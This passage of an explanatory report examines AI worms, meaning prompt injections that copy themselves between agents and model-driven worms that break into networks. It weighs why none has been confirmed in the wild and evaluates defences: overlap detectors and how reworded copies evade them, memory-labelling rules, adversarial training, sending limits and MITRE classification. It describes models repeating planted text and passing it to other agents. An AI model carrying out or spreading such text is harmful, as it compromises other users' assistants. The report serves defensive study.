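| Operation Snowball and Google's November case | Yes | No copying reported | No copying reported | Carried out the attack |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Carried out the attack |
| Anthropic's test package | Yes | None reported | No copying reported | Published the package |

Better evidence is most likely to change the entries for Moltbook and the Hugging Face intrusion. To change either one, someone would have to trace a particular text from one agent to the next.

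### Why there might be no case

The lack of a known case could mean that AI worms are rare, that nobody has noticed them, or that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. More than one of these could be true, but the last has the strongest evidence.

Criminals are willing to use worms and keep releasing them on npm, but a stolen publishing token works better for them than a model would. A token needs no expensive processors, and the worm it publishes is an exact copy. Attackers can also reach many victims from one place. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in print-server software, beginning four days after the flaws became public. The attacker probably used AI to build the attack and the list of targets. The CyberWire reports another campaign, built and launched in less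 than six hours, in which AI agents collected thousands of credentials.

An attacker who works this way can also choose the victims and stop once they have enough to sell. A worm offers less control, and criminals don't need one to steal computing power. TechRadar reports that thieves who hijacked companies' cloud and AI accounts ran up bills of more than $100,000 a day.

People who study attackers mostly expect them to keep using AI for separate parts of an attack. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet predicts this in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, giving examples including phishing and choosing exploits. In Raconteur's *AI worms*, the researcher Maor says he hasn't yet seen self-replicating malware that runs itself, because criminals are going after "lower-hanging fruit". He also thought most people on the forums his team read were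 about four years from having useful models of their own. That estimate now looks too long, since Google has found attackers using locally run models, but his point about easier targets doesn't depend on it.

If he is right, the absence may not last. Defenders spotted the Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after it appeared. If they caught every poisoned package that quickly, attackers would have more reason to pay for a worm that can find another way in. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, expects self-replicating models to arrive eventually, and tells Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that their main effect will be on the "economics between attackers and defenders". People had to adapt older malware to each new type of device, and a model could do that work.

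Poor detection is a more worrying explanation. Malbear found the telecom agent because its operator had left a directory open to the internet, and Google found its November case on an unprotected server. More careful operators might have escaped notice. GitHub's code search didn't index the testmetest worm's files because they were so large, and an early investigation concluded that only the attackers' own accounts were involved. JFrog later traced activity in real repositories back to July, about three months before anyone described the campaign.

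Some AI worms would be much harder to notice than others. Large file transfers are one sign of a weight-carrying worm that defenders could look for, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Jonas Guan, who led the Toronto study, also said in the republished article that worms behave in predictable ways that defenders can detect and block. But a prompt worm can be a single paragraph in an ordinary-looking email. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic see the text that agents send to their models, so they could notice the same paragraph appearing repeatedly. Nobody has a similar view of the text processed by agents that run on their owners' computers with open-weight models.

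This affects how much the lack of reports should reassure anyone. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that a certain type of worm has already spread somewhere. If there were a 90% chance that someone would have noticed and reported it, the lack of a report should lower that belief to about 2%:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If the chance of a report were 20%, the analyst's belief should fall only to about 17%. The figures are invented, but the first calculation better fits a large worm that carries model weights, and this one better fits a small prompt worm that did nothing conspicuous.

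Small outbreaks may well be the most likely kind. Where few agents act on strangers' messages without approval, a prompt worm might infect a second or third agent and then die out. Such an outbreak would meet all three conditions but might never be noticed. A worldwide outbreak that did obvious damage would be very hard to miss, so the lack of reports is good evidence against one.

### How long earlier malware took to reach real use

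No case of a prompt worm spreading in the wild has been confirmed in the 32 months since Morris II was published. Whether that is a long time depends on the comparison. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* mentions several earlier experimental worms, including the Xerox programs and the mobile phone worm Cabir. Some of the worms discussed earlier can be compared in a similar way, although for two of them the time is measured from a discussion or a prediction rather than a working demonstration.

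| Kind of malware | Demonstrated or described | First real use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network worm | Xerox programs, late 1970s | Morris worm, 1988 | About 10 years |
| Cross-site scripting worm | Public discussion, 2002 | Samy, 2005 | About 3 years |
| Very fast worm | Prediction, 2002 | Slammer, January 2003 | About a year or less |
| Phone worm | Cabir, June 2004 | Cabir, later in 2004 | Months |
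| Prompt worm | Morris II, March 2024 | None confirmed | 32 months so far |
| Worm that hacks with a model | Palisade, May 2026 | None confirmed | 6 months so far |

By this standard, 32 months is not unusually long, and six months is too short to mean much. Skeptics who take the wait as proof that prompt worms don't work outside a laboratory could have made the same argument about cross-site scripting worms in 2004. But the first four rows include only ideas that attackers eventually used. Other demonstrations have not led to attacks, and including them would make a real-world case look less inevitable.

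The delay also depends on what researchers release. Cabir's creators sent it to antivirus companies as a demonstration, and the same worm was soon spreading between people's phones. The Toronto team has withheld the details of its worm, so an attacker would have to rebuild much of it. Palisade has published its source code and experiment records, which lets other researchers check its results but also leaves less for an attacker to work out.

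## What would change in practice if AI worms were treated as a separate category?

A company that defends itself well against prompt injection, phishing and malware already has most of what it needs against AI worms, because a worm that can't infect its first victim can't spread. Treating worms separately would add a few measures to stop them from copying themselves. These measures apply much more to prompt worms than to worms that break into computers, and researchers have tested some of them, with mixed results.

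### Two plans for one company

Suppose a company gives its staff AI assistants that handle email and shared files. Under an ordinary security plan, it chooses models trained to resist planted instructions and limits what the assistants may do without approval. It also patches its software, divides its network so that an intruder on one machine can't reach all the others, and controls who has access to what.

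Under a wider plan, the company does all this but expects that some attacks will get through and could spread. It checks whether its assistants' messages repeat text they have just read, keeps outside text from coming back through saved files, and limits how much an assistant can send. It also decides who will warn other companies if an infected assistant has written to them.

The ordinary plan can stop a prompt worm by itself, but it can also limit what the agent can do. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang switched off permissions in one agent program. When the agent couldn't send messages, the worm stayed in its files but couldn't spread. When the agent couldn't write files, the worm could spread but didn't persist. Removing both permissions stopped the worm completely, but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. Measures aimed at copying are meant to give the same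 protection while leaving the agent useful.

### Comparing what an assistant writes with what it read

*Here Comes The AI Worm* describes the Morris II researchers' detector, Virtual Donkey, which relies on the fact that a worm of this kind has to reproduce its own text. The detector compares each draft with the emails the model has just read, using three standard measures of overlap. One counts short runs of words that both texts contain, another finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, and the third also gives credit for partial matches. A simple statistical classifier then uses the highest score on each measure to decide whether the draft contains a worm. The check is fast and cheap to run because it doesn't need another call to a language model.

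The detector's best-known result, every copy caught with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless emails, comes from a test with the same worm text and the same collection of Enron emails that the researchers had used to train it. They also tried it on less familiar material:

| What was new in the test | Copies caught at the default setting | Harmless emails flagged | Harmless emails flagged if it must catch every copy |
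|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| The harmful task (a phishing link) | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| The wording that overrides the model's rules | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| The emails (Hillary Clinton's) | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At its default setting, the detector still did well in most of these tests. But a company that insisted on catching every copy would get false alarms on about half or more of its harmless emails. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test the detector against attackers who try to evade it.

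Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a later public version, DonkeyRail, by a stricter standard. A worm's instruction has to work on the next agent, and it may still work after being reworded. Xiao's planted text told an email assistant to add seven to a ticket number, show the result, and pass the procedure on. Each of the three assistants in a chain received a new ticket number, so repeating an old answer didn't count. Xiao treated the first assistant's reply as a working copy only if both later assistants did the sum.

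OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced 19 working copies in 72 chains, and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19. It gave one of them a 1.3% probability of being a worm, although both later assistants carried out the procedure.

False alarms were a bigger problem. DonkeyRail flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies by Luna and 98 of 192 by Sol. It flagged no ordinary acknowledgements and few paraphrases, but it flagged every reply that correctly quoted an email or reused a template at the user's request. Such requests made up half of the test, probably a larger share than in most offices. When Xiao raised the threshold until one set of replies produced no false alarms, DonkeyRail caught only one of the 19 working copies and still flagged 15 of Luna's replies in a new set.

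The gap between these results and the original ones has a general explanation, which Xiao sets out mathematically. Researchers often grade a detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random worm above a random harmless message. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose half of all messages contain a telltale phrase, and the detector always scores those messages higher. If "contains the phrase" is the definition of a worm, its AUC is 1. Now suppose that this label matches a message's real behaviour only with probability *a*. A share *a* of the dangerous messages then gets high scores, and the same share of the harmless ones gets low scores. A dangerous message outranks a harmless one for certain when it scores high and the other scores low, which has probability *a*². When both score high or both score low, which has probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), it outranks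 the other half the time. The AUC for real behaviour is therefore

*a*² + *a*(1 − *a*) = *a*,

which can be anything from 0 to 1. A perfect score for spotting the text guarantees nothing about spotting the behaviour. On its original test data, DonkeyRail had an AUC of 0.998. For telling Luna's working copies from legitimate replies, the figure over two rounds of tests was 0.53, barely better than guessing. It did better, at 0.76, at telling working copies from attacks that had failed.

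Xiao's test used one harmless procedure and a few working copies, so the exact miss rate is uncertain. The false alarms on quotations are harder to dismiss, because overlap between texts doesn't indicate whether the user wanted the text copied. Xiao suggests that defenders look at permissions instead, as the CaMeL system does. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. A company could adopt such a system only to defend against injection and also make it harder for a worm to copy itself.

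### Why an unreliable detector can still stop a worm

A filter that misses 8 attacks in 19 would be a poor defence against theft, since each miss could expose somebody's mailbox, but it may be good enough against an outbreak. If a detector blocks a share *d* of the copies, the reproduction number falls from R to R × (1 − *d*), and the worm dies out once *d* is greater than 1 − 1/R. In the earlier worked example, where R is 1.6, blocking 37.5% of copies is enough to stop growth. DonkeyRail's 58% would reduce R to about 0.67.

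This is the best practical argument for thinking about copying separately. Someone who judges every defence by how many single attacks it stops would reject a tool that could end an outbreak. But the calculation assumes that every infected assistant has the detector and that nobody sends a draft after an alarm. It also assumes that attackers don't choose their wording to avoid the detector, which they probably would. At a reproduction number of 21, the low end of the AgentWorm projection, the detector would have to block more than 95% of copies to end an outbreak.

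### Keeping saved text from coming back

A filter that inspects each message can miss a worm that waits in a saved file until a scheduled task loads it, when there is no suspicious message to inspect. Zha and Wang designed a defence, RTW-A, for this delay. The software that runs the agent labels any file that may contain outside text, and the label stays with the file between sessions. It then applies four rules:

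1. The agent can't load a labelled file into its model while the model is still able to take risky actions, such as sending messages.
2. The agent can't change the files that define its identity and basic policies.
3. The agent's own notes go into a holding area. They enter its trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format and stay within limits on their source, scope, authority and lifetime.
4. Once the model has read outside text, it needs approval for risky actions, or can't take them at all, until something other than the model clears it.

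None of these rules requires the software to recognise a worm. Zha and Wang also offer a proof that an attacker's text can't be saved, return to the model and then cause a risky action. If the text returns through a file, the agent must have written it there earlier, so the first rule blocks the reading. If it arrives from outside, the fourth rule blocks the action. The proof holds only if the software monitors every such reading and action and never loses a label. If an agent can reach files by an unmonitored route, the operating system would need to provide further protection.

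In tests on one of the three agent programs, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang demonstrated. They don't give the number of trials or an error rate, and they are withholding figures on how much the defence slows the agent until the developers finish their repairs.

They report that the agents could still do their legitimate work, but this depends on the work. After Anna's assistant reads a stranger's email, it would need her approval to answer. Anything it wrote in the meantime would also carry the label, since the software can't tell which sentences the email influenced. An assistant that summarises documents for Anna would lose little, but one that answers strangers unattended would lose its main purpose. The NCSC's rule about giving a model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text would have the same effect on that second assistant.

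### Training models not to copy

OpenAI is trying to make its models less likely to repeat planted text. Wallace and colleagues describe training an attacker model, GPT-Red, against other models. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack succeeds, and the model under attack earns one when it resists and still finishes its task. The attack goals they listed in July 2026 included stealing private data, running untrusted code and deleting folders. OpenAI said in September that it had added self-copying to these goals, but it hasn't published how much this reduces copying by its models.

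There is reason to expect some improvement, because training has worked well against other attacks that GPT-Red found. In one type, the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model mistakes it for its own. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

One of the July examples came close to self-copying. Text planted in a feed of cryptocurrency data led GPT-5.4 to repeat, word for word, advice that would weaken the reader's account security. GPT-5.6 ignored the planted text. The repeated advice didn't include the instruction to repeat it, so it wouldn't have spread beyond that reader. Training against that example might well carry over to worms, but a developer would have to test for self-copying to be sure, because a model can refuse a harmful command and still pass the text on, as Kimi-K2.5 did.

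This is the easiest measure for customers to adopt, since they get it by updating their model. It doesn't protect people whose assistants run on models from developers who haven't done the training.

### Limiting how much an agent can send

The first version of the Morris II paper, as MediaPost quotes it, proposed monitoring how agents interact with each other and with outside services such as mail servers. For example, an infected assistant might suddenly write to many people at once. MediaPost's article gives no test results for this monitoring, and the benefit of a simple limit on sending messages has to be estimated.

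In the worked example, an infected agent sends 40 items before somebody cleans it, and each item causes an average of 0.04 new infections. A limit that kept the total below 25 would stop the worm from growing. But a daily limit achieves this only if somebody notices the infection soon enough, because an agent allowed five messages a day still reaches 40 in eight days. A limit also does little to stop the worm from spreading through shared files, because many colleagues can open a single file that an assistant writes. Limits are most useful for giving people or software more time to find the infection.

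### What a plan for single injections leaves out

The table shows which of these measures a company would probably have anyway. The middle column is a judgement about a typical plan, and some companies will already do more.

| Measure | In a plan for single injections? | Evidence that it stops copying |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to ignore planted instructions | Yes | Indirect, from tests of other harmful goals |
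| Approval for risky actions after reading outside text | Yes | Part of the defence that blocked all attacks in one program |
| Keeping outside text out of trusted memory | Often, because planted text can persist without spreading | Same test |
| Training models specifically not to copy | Probably not | No figures published |
| Comparing drafts with what the assistant read | No | From 100% of copies caught to 1 in 19, depending on the test and setting |
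| Limits on sending | Perhaps, against spam | No test results |
| Tracing and warning recipients | Only if private data leaked | No test results |

Tracing recipients matters even to a company that cares only about itself. If Anna's company cleans her assistant but doesn't tell Ben's company, his assistant may send the worm back the next time he writes to her.

### Worms that find their own way in

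The Toronto worm breaks into computers and copies a program, so comparing drafts or limiting emails would do nothing to stop it. The ordinary plan has to deal with it, but Guan and colleagues argue that two parts of that plan work less well than they did.

Patching one flaw doesn't stop a model-driven worm from trying another, and such a worm may also use new flaws sooner. When WannaCry spread, many organisations still hadn't installed a patch that had been available for months. The Toronto worm used public instructions to attack recently disclosed flaws, so a similar worm could start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure.

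The other weak point is control by AI model providers. A provider can cut off malware that depends on its service, such as PROMPTFLUX, which uses Gemini. But refusals, content filters and rate limits are "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers, according to CleverHans, the Toronto lab's research site.

Skeptics can reply that ordinary defences would have stopped the attacks in these tests. The Toronto worm used known flaws and common mistakes such as default passwords, which administrators know how to fix. Every machine could reach every other, so dividing the network would have cut off many of the worm's targets. Monitoring would also have had plenty of time to detect the worm, since each run lasted about seven days, as Forrester points out.

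This is a good reply for known attacks, but it relies too much on monitoring. Guan and colleagues deliberately did nothing to hide their worm, whereas a criminal would hide theirs. Dividing a network is a more dependable defence because it works whichever flaw the worm finds, while patching works only on flaws that somebody has already found and fixed.

The Toronto team's recommendations are closer to the skeptics' than its description of a "fundamentally new" threat might suggest. It recommends adapting its own worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them, and researching how to detect AI-driven worms. It also recommends wider use of network isolation and "zero trust", in which a computer has to prove it is entitled to each connection, even from inside the company's network. Both are established techniques that many companies haven't fully adopted. The team also wants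 shared standards for testing such attacks safely, and plans to release its test network so that others can try defences.

Companies that use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses will also need to check how well the agents work. Forrester advises judging them by failure rates, the quality of their work and how often they call in a person, as well as by cost.

### How MITRE classifies self-copying prompts

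MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains catalogues of attack techniques that give security teams common terms for describing incidents. ATLAS, its catalogue for AI systems, lists self-copying prompts separately, as AML.T0061. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* defines the technique as a prompt injection designed to make a model include the prompt in its output, so that the prompt can spread to other models and persist. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* lists injection itself as AML.T0051.

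MITRE's entry is a compromise between the two sides. MITRE agrees with skeptics about the cause, since it defines self-copying as a use of injection. But it also gives self-copying its own number, so a company can report that an attack copied itself, which "prompt injection" alone wouldn't convey. Such an entry takes very little effort and doesn't commit anyone to buying a new product.

PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, an unofficial copy of the entry, lists the technique as "demonstrated" and classifies it under persistence, the stage in which an attacker keeps access to a system. "Demonstrated" fits the evidence, since nobody has confirmed a case in the wild. But persistence covers only half of what a worm does, because a worm also spreads. A team that followed that label might search Anna's assistant for saved copies and never check whom it had written to.

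MITRE's definition also leaves out the Toronto worm, which copies a program and can spread without passing a prompt between models. In AI safety, "self-replication" usually refers to a model's ability to make working copies of itself, which is the red line that the Fudan researchers said two models had crossed. In a prompt worm, the model copies only text. A developer could therefore prevent its model from copying its own files and still sell an email assistant that spreads Morris II.

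### What a wrong classification would cost

If a separate category turns out to be unnecessary, creating one would mainly waste people's attention. Suppose the assistants at Anna's company draft 10,000 harmless emails a day. A detector like Virtual Donkey that wrongly flagged 1.5% of them would interrupt staff 150 times a day. At the 12.3% false-alarm rate from the Clinton emails, it would interrupt them 1,230 times. Even if ten real copies of a worm appeared in one day and the detector caught them all, only 10 of 160 alarms would be genuine at the lower rate. On most days, every alarm would be false. People who already approve 97% of an agent's requests would soon learn to dismiss these alarms too, and they might then dismiss a warning about something else.

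Security budgets are also limited. Worms that steal publishing credentials have infected hundreds of real software packages, while AI worms have so far spread only in tests. A software company should therefore protect its publishing credentials before buying a detector for AI worms.

If the category is necessary and nobody creates it, the harm falls largely on other people. Anna's company has good reason to protect its own mailboxes, but it doesn't pay for the damage if its assistants infect fifty suppliers. Each supplier might record one prompt injection, clean one assistant and close the case. Nobody would see an outbreak, because nobody would have the job of connecting the reports. After the 1988 worm exposed a similar gap, DARPA funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon to fill it.

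Such centres now exist and could handle an AI worm, so skeptics can fairly say that no new institution is needed. But the centres would still depend on companies to tell them that an attack had copied itself, what the text looked like and where it went. To do that, a company needs a label like MITRE's, a record of what each assistant read and sent, and a person whose job is to pass the information on. These cost much less than a detector that interrupts staff all day, and the records would also help after an ordinary injection. A company whose assistants write to other companies unattended has good reason to arrange them now, even if it never buys a product designed for worms.
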